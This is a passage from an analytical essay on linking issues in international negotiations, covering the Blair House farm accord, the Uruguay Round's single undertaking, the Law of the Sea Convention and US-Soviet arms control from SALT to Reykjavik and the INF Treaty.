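A designer can check for harm of this kind by listing every affected state that isn't at the table, estimating each one's loss from the package, and asking whether the states making the deal could compensate them and still want it. In the example with scores of +3 and −2, A and B gain 2 between them and C loses 4, so they could not. With +5 instead of +3, they gain 6 and could pay C its 4 and keep 1 each. They may have good reasons not to pay in cash, but if their gains are too small to cover C's loss, the package is probably moving a loss rather than creating a gain. The designer should then ask what would happen if other states copied the trade, since repeated losses may ruin C even if it can bear the first.

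The answer also depends on what the outsiders would have had without the package. This was in dispute when the United States and the European Community (EC) settled their quarrel over farm subsidies in 1992.

### The Blair House farm accord

The quarrel had held up the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that began in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In December 1991 GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, tried to break the deadlock with a draft agreement for all the members. According to Hassan's *Agreement on Agriculture in the Uruguay Round of GATT* (1996), the EC would not accept all of it and spent most of 1992 negotiating with the United States. The two reached the Blair House accord that November. In *Remarks Announcing the Agreement on Agricultural Trade With the European Community* (1992), President George H. W. Bush presented the accord as a package that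 should allow the global talks to conclude successfully.

The two powers then had to get their terms into the agreement that covered everyone else. Andriessen's *Corn Gluten Feed and Malt-Barley Sprouts Exchange of Letters* (1992), in which the EC's trade commissioner and his American counterpart, Carla Hills, confirmed the details, is accompanied by a list of changes to Dunkel's draft "required" by the accord. Dunkel had wanted governments to cut the volume of their subsidised exports by 24 percent. The accord reduced the cut to 21 percent, which let them subsidise about 4 percent more exports at the end of the period than under his draft. He had also wanted cuts in domestic support for each product. The accord required only a 20 percent cut in the total, so a government could protect support for one crop by cutting more from another. It also exempted direct payments to farmers under programmes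 that limited production, and gave subsidies within the limits more protection against legal challenges.

Both sides had payments that the exemption would cover. In June 1993 an Irish minister told parliament that Dunkel's text would have restricted the EC's new compensation payments to farmers and that he was "very pleased" with the change, though he still had major difficulties with other parts of the accord (Oireachtas, 1993). That September, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that France rejected the accord outright and that the American trade representative, Mickey Kantor, refused to reopen it.

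The most obvious outsiders were the Cairns Group, fourteen farm exporters including Argentina, Australia and Thailand, whose farmers had to compete with the subsidised exports. Raghavan (1993), in *GATT Talks Outlook Remain Cloudy*, reported that Argentina's negotiator said his country was sticking to Dunkel's draft and that watering it down was against its interest. In October the group declared that it was "not party to the Blair House accord", which it said would dilute the draft. But it did not threaten to veto the result, the trade bulletin SUNS reported in *Weakening Blair House Will Jeopardise Outcome* (1993).

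These exporters did worse than they would have under Dunkel's draft, but probably better than if the talks had collapsed, because even the weaker terms obliged rich governments to cut subsidies that earlier rounds had barely touched. The EC's refusal suggests that collapse was the more realistic alternative, so the exporters were in a better position than C in the example, which ends up below zero. This also explains why they complained but did not walk out. Anderson, in *US-EC Farm Trade Confrontation*, asked whether the accord would satisfy the other GATT members as well as its makers, and thought it might, partly because it would do little to open up politically difficult products such as dairy and sugar. That made it easier for the protected farmers to accept but left less for the exporters.

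Countries that imported food had different interests. A World Bank and OECD study had found that the farm reforms in Dunkel's draft would cause losses in sub-Saharan Africa and some other poor countries, including a loss of 0.2 percent for Indonesia. Importers may well lose when rich countries stop subsidising the food they sell. If so, the accord, which weakened the subsidy cuts, was slightly better for them than the draft the exporters were defending. According to SUNS, the Cairns ministers, whose group included Indonesia, cited the study's estimate of global economic gains but seemed to back away when reporters asked about the losses.

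The final farm agreement kept the 21 percent cut in volumes and the 20 percent cut in total support. The accompanying texts included a decision on the least-developed and food-importing countries, so negotiators recognised that some of them might need help. Hassan expected the agreement to have only small effects on world prices, which would have limited both the importers' losses and the exporters' gains.

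The outsiders had little time to work this out. On 3 December 1993, SUNS (1993) reported that many developing-country delegations feared there would be no serious multilateral talks in Geneva before the following Tuesday. The texts were due to be final on 13 December, six days after that Tuesday.

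## Deciding how tightly to tie the issues together

Every participant in the Uruguay Round had to accept every result, so the Cairns Group could not reject the farm terms that the United States and the European Community had settled at Blair House and accept the rest. Governments don't have to tie issues this tightly, and they didn't in earlier trade rounds. A looser link makes it easier for a party to take its gain without delivering what it promised in return, while a tight link means that a dispute over one issue can hold up all the others.

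### From parallel talks to a single undertaking

In parallel talks, the loosest arrangement, negotiators discuss several issues over the same period but can finish any of them without the others. This suits governments that are unsure whether the issues belong together, because a stall on one issue doesn't block a finished agreement on another. But it gives governments little reason to make painful concessions. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, gives the example of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, whose members discussed many sectors in 1998 but let each country set its own pace. Japan refused even a small concession on fish products, and Japanese business stayed largely silent.

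An informal understanding ties the issues together more tightly. Nixon and Sato had one on Okinawa and textiles, and Russia and the EU seem to have had one on Kyoto. Leaders can deny such a link in public, which helps when voters would find it offensive. But neither side can prove what the other promised, and a legislature that never heard of the bargain has no reason to honour it.

Governments can also sign separate treaties and agree that one will take effect only when the other does. West Germany and the Soviet Union did something like this in 1972. Bonn would not ratify its treaty with Moscow without a settlement on access to West Berlin, and Moscow would not complete the Berlin settlement until Bonn ratified. Both took effect on 3 June. Conditional entry into force removes the risk of going first and lets specialists negotiate each text separately. But once both treaties are in force,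 the condition does nothing to make either side keep its promises.

Negotiators can tie the issues more tightly by putting everything into one treaty and forbidding reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from some provisions of a treaty it joins. A state then can't ratify the parts it likes and drop the concessions it made for them, though it can still stay out of the whole treaty.

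The single undertaking is the tightest choice, because it covers an organisation's entire membership. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, points out that the rule helps small members make the most of their veto, because the others cannot easily ignore them. It is also hardest on these members, because a small delegation has to follow every subject at once.

### How the Uruguay Round became one package

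The negotiators of the Uruguay Round were reacting to the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979, whose opening declaration had called the talks "one undertaking". According to Wolfe, the phrase did not affect the outcome. The Tokyo Round produced ten agreements, and each country could choose which to join. Schoppa writes in *Agricultural Trade* that negotiators treated farming as a side issue and that Japan kept quotas on goods from oranges to canned pineapples.

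Most developing countries refused several of the new agreements but still benefited from the tariff cuts that rich countries made for one another. The GATT's most-favoured-nation rule obliged each member to give all the others its best tariff terms. American officials came to see this as free riding.

By the mid-1980s Washington wanted a new round of trade talks that would include services. Ten developing countries, led by Brazil and India, resisted. In June 1986 they proposed talks on goods alone, to begin only after commitments to add no new trade restrictions and to remove existing ones that broke the rules, as Raghavan (1986) reported in *MTNs in Goods, After Commitments on Standstill and Rollback*.

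Ministers compromised that September at Punta del Este in Uruguay by launching goods and services as one political undertaking but two legally separate negotiations, according to Raghavan (1986), in *Politically Single, Legally Separate MTNs in Goods and Services*. The GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986) gave them four years to finish. Patel (2003), in *Single Undertaking*, quotes the clause that mattered most later, which made the launch and conduct of the negotiations and the implementation of their results "parts of a single undertaking". The clause was in the half of the declaration on goods, which also covered intellectual property and investment. It therefore tied those two subjects to agriculture and textiles but did not formally apply to services.

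The United Nations' *Trade and Development Report 1994* (1994) describes the clause as a safeguard against a partial result that would again neglect agriculture and textiles. If so, it was originally meant to protect countries that exported food and clothing, many of them poor. The declaration did not provide for a new organisation.

In the deal that took shape over the next few years, developing countries accepted minimum standards for patents, copyrights and trademarks, along with a framework of rules for trade in services. In return, rich countries accepted limits on farm protection and agreed to phase out their quotas on textile imports over ten years. Wolfe writes that developing countries may not have wanted the rules on intellectual property or investment, but had to accept something in those areas in return for new limits on rich countries in textiles and tropical products. Davis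 reports that the EC joined the farm talks only on the promise that financial and other services would be negotiated too.

The four years ended with a meeting in Brussels in December 1990. Latin American delegations walked out, saying they would not negotiate on anything until the United States, the EC and Japan agreed to serious farm reform. The 1986 clause was working as its supporters had hoped, with food exporters holding back results that rich countries wanted. A year later Arthur Dunkel put every subject into one draft. After Blair House and another year of argument, negotiators substantially finished the round on 15 December 1993. The WTO's *Marrakesh Declaration of 15 April 1994* (1994) lists 124 governments and the EC as participants.

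### Leaving the old GATT

Meanwhile, American and European officials had agreed in 1991 on a way to close the round, which they called "the power play" (Steinberg 2009, *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*). Both sides would withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign GATT 1994, a legally separate treaty with the same substance. Withdrawal would end their duty to give most-favoured-nation treatment to the old treaty's members, and they would offer it again only to countries that accepted all the round's multilateral agreements. A country that refused would be left in the old GATT without the world's two largest markets.

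Suppose a country values the new rules on patents and services at −5 and the new market access for its textiles and food at +3. Compared with the old GATT, the package is worth −2, so the country should refuse it. But if refusing also means losing existing market access worth 10, the choice is between −2 and −10, and the country signs. The power play made the no-agreement outcome worse without changing the package.

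Wolfe lists three accounts of when the single undertaking came to mean this. In one, the drafters put the clause into the 1986 declaration to get around the Brazilian and Indian demand to keep services out. In another, American negotiators turned to it in 1990, when they began to worry that the round would produce fragmented results, as the previous one had. In the third, it became prominent in 1991, when plans for a common dispute settlement system suggested that the agreements should share one legal structure. The first account concerns a rule for running the talks and the other two concern a way of ending them, so they conflict less than they seem to. *Revisiting the single undertaking* (2011) makes a similar distinction between the procedural device of 1986 and the final package deal.

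### Exchange or coercion

Those who see the Uruguay Round as a mutual exchange can point to what the large powers gave up. The United States first demanded an end to farm subsidies but settled for much less. Japan partly opened its rice market, and the EC agreed to cut its subsidies. Smaller countries also gained a dispute system in which the losing government could no longer block a ruling. Steinberg notes that much of the world wanted this system in order to challenge trade penalties that the United States imposed unilaterally. Patel reports that Julio Lacarte Muro, a Uruguayan ambassador who chaired one of the negotiating groups, argued that a single undertaking would help developing countries because gains in one area could offset concessions in another.

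Steinberg (2002) gives the harsher reading in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*. He found that governments had launched trade rounds through bargaining under the rules, which tends to give roughly balanced results, but had closed them through bargaining based on power, which gives lopsided results that may leave some members worse off. Patel goes further, calling the final meaning of the single undertaking a virtually non-consensual interpretation that let the large powers impose the results. This criticism might be expected from Patel, who wrote for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. Steinberg's account is harder to dismiss as a complaint from the losing side, because he had been a lawyer in the office of the United States Trade Representative.

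The contents of the package look like an exchange, while the power play explains why almost no country stayed out. A country's consent alone doesn't show whether it expected to gain or was avoiding a larger loss, because a country that would lose 2 by signing and 10 by staying out will sign just as readily as one that expects to gain 3.

It is hard to establish who gained, but the timing favoured rich countries. Most developing countries had to apply the main intellectual property rules from 2000, while importers could keep about half of their textile trade under quota until the phase-out ended at the start of 2005. By the late 1990s developing countries were complaining so widely about the cost of carrying out their commitments that, according to Wolfe, the dispute slowed the launch of another round. Patel quotes the head of the UN's trade and development body, who warned in 1999 that developing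 countries could "end up again" with 10 per cent of the benefits and the other side with 90, though these figures were rhetorical rather than measured.

Judging the result requires comparing it with what would have happened without the ultimatum, perhaps the old GATT with textile quotas still in place. By that standard, some textile exporters may have gained even from a forced bargain. A country that exported little clothing or food and imported its medicines probably did worse.

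Steinberg doubts that anyone could repeat the manoeuvre. By 2009 the EC had preferential trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had them with 15. Each agreement guarantees the partner market access that would survive an American or European exit from the WTO. Developing countries also learned to link issues among themselves. A large power can draw a member away from a coalition with a better offer more easily when the coalition defends a single demand than when it defends a list that includes something for every member.

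### What the Doha mandate tied together

Ministers used the phrase again in November 2001, when they launched the next round in Doha, Qatar. Under paragraph 47 of the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration* (2001), the conduct and conclusion of the talks and the entry into force of their results are parts of a single undertaking. Wolfe explains the three terms. "Conduct" means that talks on all subjects go forward at the same time. "Conclusion" means that nothing is agreed until every subject is agreed and every member agrees. "Entry into force" means that the new rules bind no member until they bind all.

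The last of these is the most demanding. Wolfe found it hard to imagine a complicated package taking effect everywhere at once, given how long governments had taken to ratify the Uruguay Round. But he also saw why members would want this, since each has a different set of important trading partners and fears making a concession to one that then fails to ratify.

Paragraph 47 exempts the talks on improving dispute settlement from the single undertaking. It also lets members put early agreements into effect, provisionally or permanently, as long as they count them when judging the round's overall balance. The Punta del Este declaration had contained much the same exception for early agreements. Because members can still weigh an early agreement when they settle the rest, an "early harvest" does not quite contradict the single undertaking, a possibility Patel raises.

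But an early agreement can leave the remaining talks with fewer supporters. In the 1990s WTO members reached separate agreements on telecommunications, financial services and information technology. Wolfe thinks these agreements may have caused some of the Doha Round's trouble, because their supporters already had what they wanted and no longer pressed their governments for a wider deal.

The mandate also included no way to measure the balance it required. In 2005 ministers called for a comparably high level of ambition in opening markets for farm and industrial goods. The chair of the talks on industrial goods noted that members had not agreed on a method for comparing the two, and that each insisted on judging the balance for itself.

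It is unclear whether the single undertaking slows negotiations. The Kennedy Round of the 1960s, with 62 participants and no such rule, took about three years. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took more than seven. But membership, the difficulty of the subjects and the tightness of the rule all increased between the two rounds, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor. Looser talks have not clearly done better. Separate negotiations on agriculture and services began in 2000 and, in Wolfe's words, "went nowhere". He concluded in 2008 that the WTO could not succeed without the single undertaking, though the Doha Round later failed with the rule in place.

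### The Law of the Sea Convention

Wolfe found only one close precedent for the trade rule, the single negotiating text on which the United Nations based its law of the sea treaty. The treaty conference met from 1973 to 1982, and its members agreed to seek consensus and vote only as a last resort. Coastal states wanted wider territorial seas and control over fish and oil far from shore. The United States, the Soviet Union and other naval powers wanted to keep their passage through straits that wider territorial seas would enclose. Developing countries wanted a share of the wealth on the deep seabed, which then seemed likely to support a large mining industry.

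The convention gave each group something. It allowed territorial seas of up to 12 nautical miles and economic zones of up to 200, and guaranteed passage through international straits. It also created an International Seabed Authority to license mining in the deep ocean and run its own mining company, the Enterprise.

Article 309 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids reservations except where the convention expressly allows them. Without that ban, a coastal state could have claimed its economic zone but exempted its straits from the right of passage, and a country with mining companies could have kept the right of passage but exempted itself from the International Seabed Authority.

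Ronald Reagan's administration rejected the whole treaty because of the mining rules. The rules limited production and required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise. They also gave the United States no assured seat on the Authority's council and would have let other states amend the mining system without American consent. The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign.

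The following March he proclaimed an American economic zone of 200 miles and said that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea. His administration held that these rules were already customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who presided over the end of the conference, had objected that states could not pick parts of a package of compromises. In practice the United States did much of that, claiming an economic zone and continuing to send its navy through the straits while owing nothing to the Authority.

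Britain and West Germany also declined to sign, and most other industrial countries signed without ratifying. By November 1993 sixty countries, nearly all of them developing, had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. They were about to set up a mining authority without the states that had the mining companies and would have paid most of its costs. Seabed mining also looked much less profitable than it had in the 1970s.

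Governments had been discussing changes since 1990 under the UN Secretary-General. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that was officially about implementing the mining rules but in substance rewrote them. It removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also reserved a council seat for the largest economy and let groups of states on the council block decisions. Any state that ratifies the convention now also accepts the 1994 agreement, which prevails where the two conflict. The separate agreement let governments replace one part of the package without reopening the bargain over straits and economic zones. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within a few years. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never consented to American membership.

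Under the ban on reservations, no party exempted itself from the seabed rules. But the ban failed to bring in the states whose money and technology the seabed system needed, because waiting lost them little and got them better terms. In the trade case, a country that stayed out stood to lose its largest export markets. Before choosing a tight rule, a designer should work out what a state would lose by rejecting the whole package. If a state can enjoy the best parts from outside, a ban on reservations may lead it to stay out.

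### Winning ratification at home

Farm protection costs each consumer a little and brings each farmer a great deal, so farmers organise much more than consumers do. Davis's *Introduction* to *Food Fights over Free Trade* (2003) describes the opposition this produced during the Uruguay Round. Japanese farmers drove tractors through central Tokyo and delivered petitions from nearly ten million supporters. In France, farmers ransacked a McDonald's, and attackers bombed public buildings 29 times in a year. Yet by the end of 1993 both Japan and the EC had accepted the farm agreement.

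A carmaker has reason to oppose farmers who resist beef imports only if its own access to foreign markets depends on a deal that includes beef. Trade and industry ministries then have the same interest and can argue for it inside the government. When Dunkel issued his single draft in December 1991, Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Davis argues that businesses will make this effort only if they believe they can't get their own agreement without one on agriculture, which is why the formal rules of the round matter.

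American negotiators were familiar with this sort of package because the Trade Act of 1974 required them to submit the results of the Tokyo Round to Congress as a single bill. Wolfe mentions a suggestion that they later wanted other governments to face a similar constraint.

This seems to conflict with the state constitutions Kadane studied, which voters rejected as packages but passed in pieces. The difference is probably that a trade package adds opponents, as those constitutions did, but also recruits exporters who would otherwise have stayed out of the fight. A designer should therefore ask whether the groups that gain are organised, and whether they would lose anything if the painful part failed. The American navy, for example, has long wanted the United States to join the Law of the Sea Convention, but the country already claims most of the navigation rights in it, which weakens the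 case for putting political effort into a Senate vote.

Exporters' support may not be enough. When Japan's government ratified the farm agreement, it also paid the losers directly by passing a $6 billion package for rural areas.

### Testing the effect on farm trade

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested the argument on American farm negotiations with Japan and the EU from 1970 to 1999. She found that an institutionalised link between farm and industrial issues encouraged both Japan and the EU to open their farm markets. Her 2001 working paper describes the design and gives an early version of the figures. She divided the negotiations into 267 cases, 153 with Japan and 114 with the EU. Each case covers one product or group of products, so a large round counts as many cases.

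She recorded whether each case ended in no, minor or major liberalisation, and scored its link to other sectors from 0 to 3. Talks on agriculture alone scored 0. Loosely linked talks across several sectors, such as those in APEC, scored 1, and the Tokyo Round scored 2. The Uruguay Round scored 3, as did a few legal disputes that joined farm and industrial goods in one complaint. She then estimated how much each feature of a negotiation changed the chance of major liberalisation, holding the others at their average. Her controls included economic growth, government budgets and the product's importance to American exporters.

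| Change in the negotiation | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest link instead of none | +70 points | +41 points |
| GATT ruling against the policy | +66 points | No clear effect |
| Formal GATT consultations before any ruling | No clear effect | +24 points |
| Strongest American threat instead of none | +38 points | No clear effect |

The estimates are rough. The estimate for Japan's response to a link has a margin of 11 points either way, and the one for EU consultations could be anywhere from 0 to 47. Still, a strong link had the largest estimated effect in both columns.

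Davis also found that American threats worked in Japan mainly when the ruling Liberal Democratic Party was secure. The chance of major liberalisation in response to a specific threat was 15 percent if the party held 40 percent of the seats in the lower house, and 74 percent if it held 60 percent. She did not find that the effect of linkage depended on the party's strength in this way. This fits the idea that a package makes a concession easier to defend at home, while a threat makes it harder.

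The main difficulty is that most of the evidence for a strong link comes from the Uruguay Round, which supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. Beef and wheat are separate cases in the data, but the same governments settled them in the same months under the same pressures. The round also differed from the Tokyo Round in other ways. For instance, the United States opened its own protected farm products to negotiation, which it had not done in the 1970s.

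The link score is partly a judgement about how the talks went. Davis gave the Uruguay Round a high score because of its opening mandate, but also because of the Latin American walkout in 1990 and Dunkel's single draft a year later. The score describes the negotiating setting and doesn't record whether anyone offered a particular industrial concession for a particular farm one. In measuring outcomes, she counted replacing a quota with a tariff as major liberalisation. The Uruguay Round required this for most farm products, and some of the new tariffs were high enough to keep imports out.

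Her own list of beef negotiations shows how much a single product can differ from the average. Japan expanded its beef quota in the Tokyo Round and again after bilateral talks in 1984. It abolished the quota in 1988, during a GATT legal dispute that had no link to industrial goods. The Uruguay Round then brought only a lower tariff. In the EU, the largest change did come from the Uruguay Round, which cut export subsidies for beef by 38 percent, but the ban on hormone-treated beef remained in place despite bilateral talks, American sanctions and rulings against it.

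Governments also choose where to negotiate, and they may take an issue to a trade round because they already expect to change their position on it. The data cover one sector and the demands of one country with an unusually large market. They end in 1999, so they include the tight package that succeeded but not the Doha Round.

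## Trading across security issues: arms control and alliances

A government can usually try to repair a bad farm deal in the next round, but it may not get a second chance after giving up a weapon in return for a promise, and it often can't see whether the other side is keeping that promise. The United States and the Soviet Union still linked security issues to one another, with very mixed results.

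### Missile defences and missiles in 1972

In the late 1960s both superpowers were deploying long-range nuclear missiles and starting to build defences against them. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and expects 100 to survive a surprise attack. If the attacker has no defences, those 100 are enough to deter it. If the attacker has a few hundred good interceptors, they may stop all 100, so the country will want more missiles and will hesitate to limit them while the other side is free to build interceptors. Limits on missiles and limits on defences were therefore substantively linked, in Haas's sense.

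The two governments still disagreed about negotiating the issues together. Moscow wanted to start with a treaty on missile defences alone, because it feared the more advanced American system, Safeguard. Washington refused. It had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967 while the Soviet Union was still adding them quickly, and Safeguard was one of the few things it could trade for a halt to the Soviet buildup. Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, reached a compromise in private. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on a treaty on missile defences but would agree on some limits on offensive weapons at the same time.

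Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both texts in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile, and both sides went on to fit missiles with several warheads each.

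Because one half of the deal could expire before the other, the American delegation declared that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if five years passed without fuller limits on offensive weapons. No such limits followed in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it left for other reasons. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty against land-based missiles with several warheads, which its parliament had approved on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. START II never entered into force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Thirty years after the original bargain, Russia still treated limits on missiles as depending on limits on defences.

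### Arms talks in return for Soviet restraint

Nixon and Kissinger, who took office in January 1969, tried to make a much wider link. They believed Moscow wanted talks on strategic arms, and they meant to delay these until it helped elsewhere, above all by pressing North Vietnam to settle the war and by restraining its Arab allies. That April Kissinger suggested to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that Cyrus Vance go to Moscow as a senior envoy to discuss arms and Vietnam together, but Moscow never replied. Congress, the State Department and several allies wanted arms talks soon, and in June Washington offered to begin them anyway. The talks opened in Helsinki in November without any Soviet concession on Vietnam.

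Washington wanted limits on Soviet missiles, so it would have hurt itself by withholding the arms control talks. It had the same difficulty with Canada, whose defence it could not credibly threaten to abandon. Musgrave treats American bargaining with allies as close to an ultimatum from a superior to an inferior. Nixon could deal with Sato more or less in this way, but not with Brezhnev. Brezhnev also did not fully control what Nixon was asking for, since Hanoi could turn to China if Moscow pressed too hard.

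In May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon announced that he was mining North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships lay at anchor. Several of his advisers expected Brezhnev to cancel the summit, but he went ahead because he wanted the missile agreements and West Germany's parliament was about to vote on its treaty with Moscow. Kissinger could reasonably take this as proof that good relations gave the Soviet Union something to lose. But Brezhnev had kept Vietnam and arms control separate, whereas Kissinger had asked in 1969 for them to be linked.

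Linking arms control to the Middle East had little effect on either issue. During the war of October 1973, Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to Egypt, and Washington put its forces on a worldwide alert. The arms talks continued and produced an outline of a new agreement a year later.

Linking arms control to Soviet conduct did more harm to the next treaty, SALT II, which set equal ceilings on missiles and bombers. President Jimmy Carter signed it in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Both governments still largely kept to its limits for several years, presumably because they had wanted them from the start.

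### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

Senator Henry Jackson thought the 1972 missile limits were too generous to Moscow. He pushed to make US trade concessions depend on Soviet emigration policy, a link that neither Nixon nor Brezhnev wanted. In August 1972 the Soviet government had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, most of them Jews hoping to leave for Israel. Two months later it signed a trade agreement under which the United States would extend most-favoured-nation tariffs if Congress consented. Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying those tariffs, along with government credits, to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive the ban one year at a time.

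The threat seems to have had some early effect, since Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating. But in October 1974 Jackson told reporters that he expected 60,000 exit visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had never accepted that number, and he rejected it in a private letter to Kissinger. Congress also put a low ceiling on credits. The amendment became law in January 1975 as part of the Trade Act of 1974, and within two weeks Moscow cancelled the trade agreement.

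| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (approximate) | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | Before the improvement of the early 1970s |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress debates the amendment |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Dispute over the assurances |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Amendment in force, trade agreement cancelled |
| 1979 | 51,000 | SALT II signed |
| 1984 | 900 | Arms talks suspended |
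| 1987 | 8,000 | Treaty on intermediate missiles signed |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |

Soviet emigration fell when the amendment took effect, nearly quadrupled by 1979 and then almost stopped, although the law stayed the same. These changes followed the general state of US-Soviet relations far more closely than they followed the amendment. The amendment's defenders plausibly argue that Moscow allowed the 1979 peak in the hope of winning a waiver and votes in the Senate. If so, Moscow was responding to the prospect of a reward, after four years in which the penalty had not persuaded it to let more people leave.

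Publicity probably hurt as well. Sato could keep his bargain secret, but Brezhnev would have had to accept a foreign senator's quota publicly. Romania and Hungary, smaller countries with less prestige at stake or more need of lower tariffs, both accepted the emigration condition in the 1970s. Congress did not lift the law for Russia until December 2012, about two decades after Russians became free to leave.

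### Reykjavik

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, the Americans expected to prepare for a later summit, but Gorbachev arrived with a complete package covering three subjects. The two sides would halve their strategic weapons, those able to reach each other's territory from home. They would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and Gorbachev dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French missiles too. They would also promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and, during that time, to test space-based defences only in laboratories.

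The last part was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme Reagan had announced in 1983 to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev's reasoning was the same as Washington's in 1971, with the roles reversed. If the Soviet Union cut its missiles by half, a partial shield might stop the rest.

Paul Nitze for the Americans and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev for the Soviets worked through the first night on strategic weapons. They agreed to limit each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and they settled on a rule for counting the bombs that aircraft carry. The next morning Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each side would keep only 100 intermediate-range warheads and none in Europe, with the Soviet warheads in Asia and the American ones in the United States.

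By the afternoon, Reagan and Gorbachev were proposing much deeper cuts. The Americans offered to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years, and the Soviets proposed eliminating all strategic weapons instead. Reagan then said he would be willing to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether, and Gorbachev agreed. But any deal depended on SDI. Reagan would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years if he could continue the tests his government believed it allowed, including some outside the laboratory. Gorbachev insisted on limiting tests to the laboratory. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and they left without signing anything.

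Reagan had also offered to share the missile defense system once it was finished. Gorbachev said he couldn't take this seriously from a country that wouldn't share oil equipment or even milking machines. The offer could not make up for the missiles he would have to destroy first, because it depended on a different president handing over the most advanced technology in the American arsenal ten years later.

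SDI worked like issue Z in the earlier arithmetic, the addition that turns an acceptable package into one that a party refuses. Reagan wanted the missile cuts, but he valued an unrestricted SDI more. Negotiators could not simply remove SDI as they could Z, because Gorbachev thought deep cuts in strategic missiles would be dangerous without the limit on defences. There was therefore no zone of agreement on strategic missiles, whether SDI was in the package or not. A space shield had much less to do with intermediate missiles, though, and both leaders were already willing to take those out of Europe.

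### Untying the package

Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package on 28 February 1987 for several reasons. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, was arguing in Moscow that SDI would never work against a determined opponent and that the Soviet Union should stop holding up agreements over it. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to break up the package before the Reagan administration ran out of time. The American missiles in West Germany could also reach Soviet territory in minutes, so removing them was valuable whatever happened with SDI.

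In July Gorbachev gave up the remaining 100 warheads, and on 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors had monitored the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it said broke the limit.

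Gorbachev continued to make cuts in strategic weapons conditional on limits to SDI for another two and a half years. His foreign minister dropped the condition in September 1989. By then, Congress had restricted SDI's testing and budget, and the programme never went on to put an interceptor in space. The two sides signed the resulting treaty, START I, in July 1991.

Many participants, including Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, came to see Reykjavik as the meeting that made these treaties possible. The treaties' terms partly support this view. START I contains the same ceilings of 1,600 and 6,000 that Nitze and Akhromeyev reached overnight, and the INF Treaty started from the numbers the leaders settled the next morning. Negotiating a package probably helped the two sides make so much progress so quickly. Neither side would be bound by any part of the package unless they agreed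 on all of it, so each could show how far it would go without making a permanent concession.

That protection did not last. Gorbachev had shown the Americans that he could accept having no missiles in Europe, and when he separated the issue from the package four months later, he got nothing on SDI in return. Any case for Reykjavik must also account for earlier progress on intermediate missiles. Reagan had proposed eliminating them in 1981, and the two leaders' statement at their 1985 Geneva summit had mentioned a separate interim agreement on them. Gorbachev might have had the INF Treaty a year sooner without the package. It is harder to see what he could have done faster on strategic weapons, where the link was real.

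Musgrave remarks that the more similar two issues are, the more easily negotiators can substitute one for the other, and gives the example of submarine-launched and ground-based missiles. That may be why the two sides had so little trouble with numbers of missiles and warheads in Reykjavik. They could trade more of one weapon for fewer of another, but nobody had a way to decide how many warheads were worth a research programme that Reagan thought might end the nuclear threat.

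### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is a package deal that now covers 191 states, nearly all of the world's. The states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and other parties promise to help them use it. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

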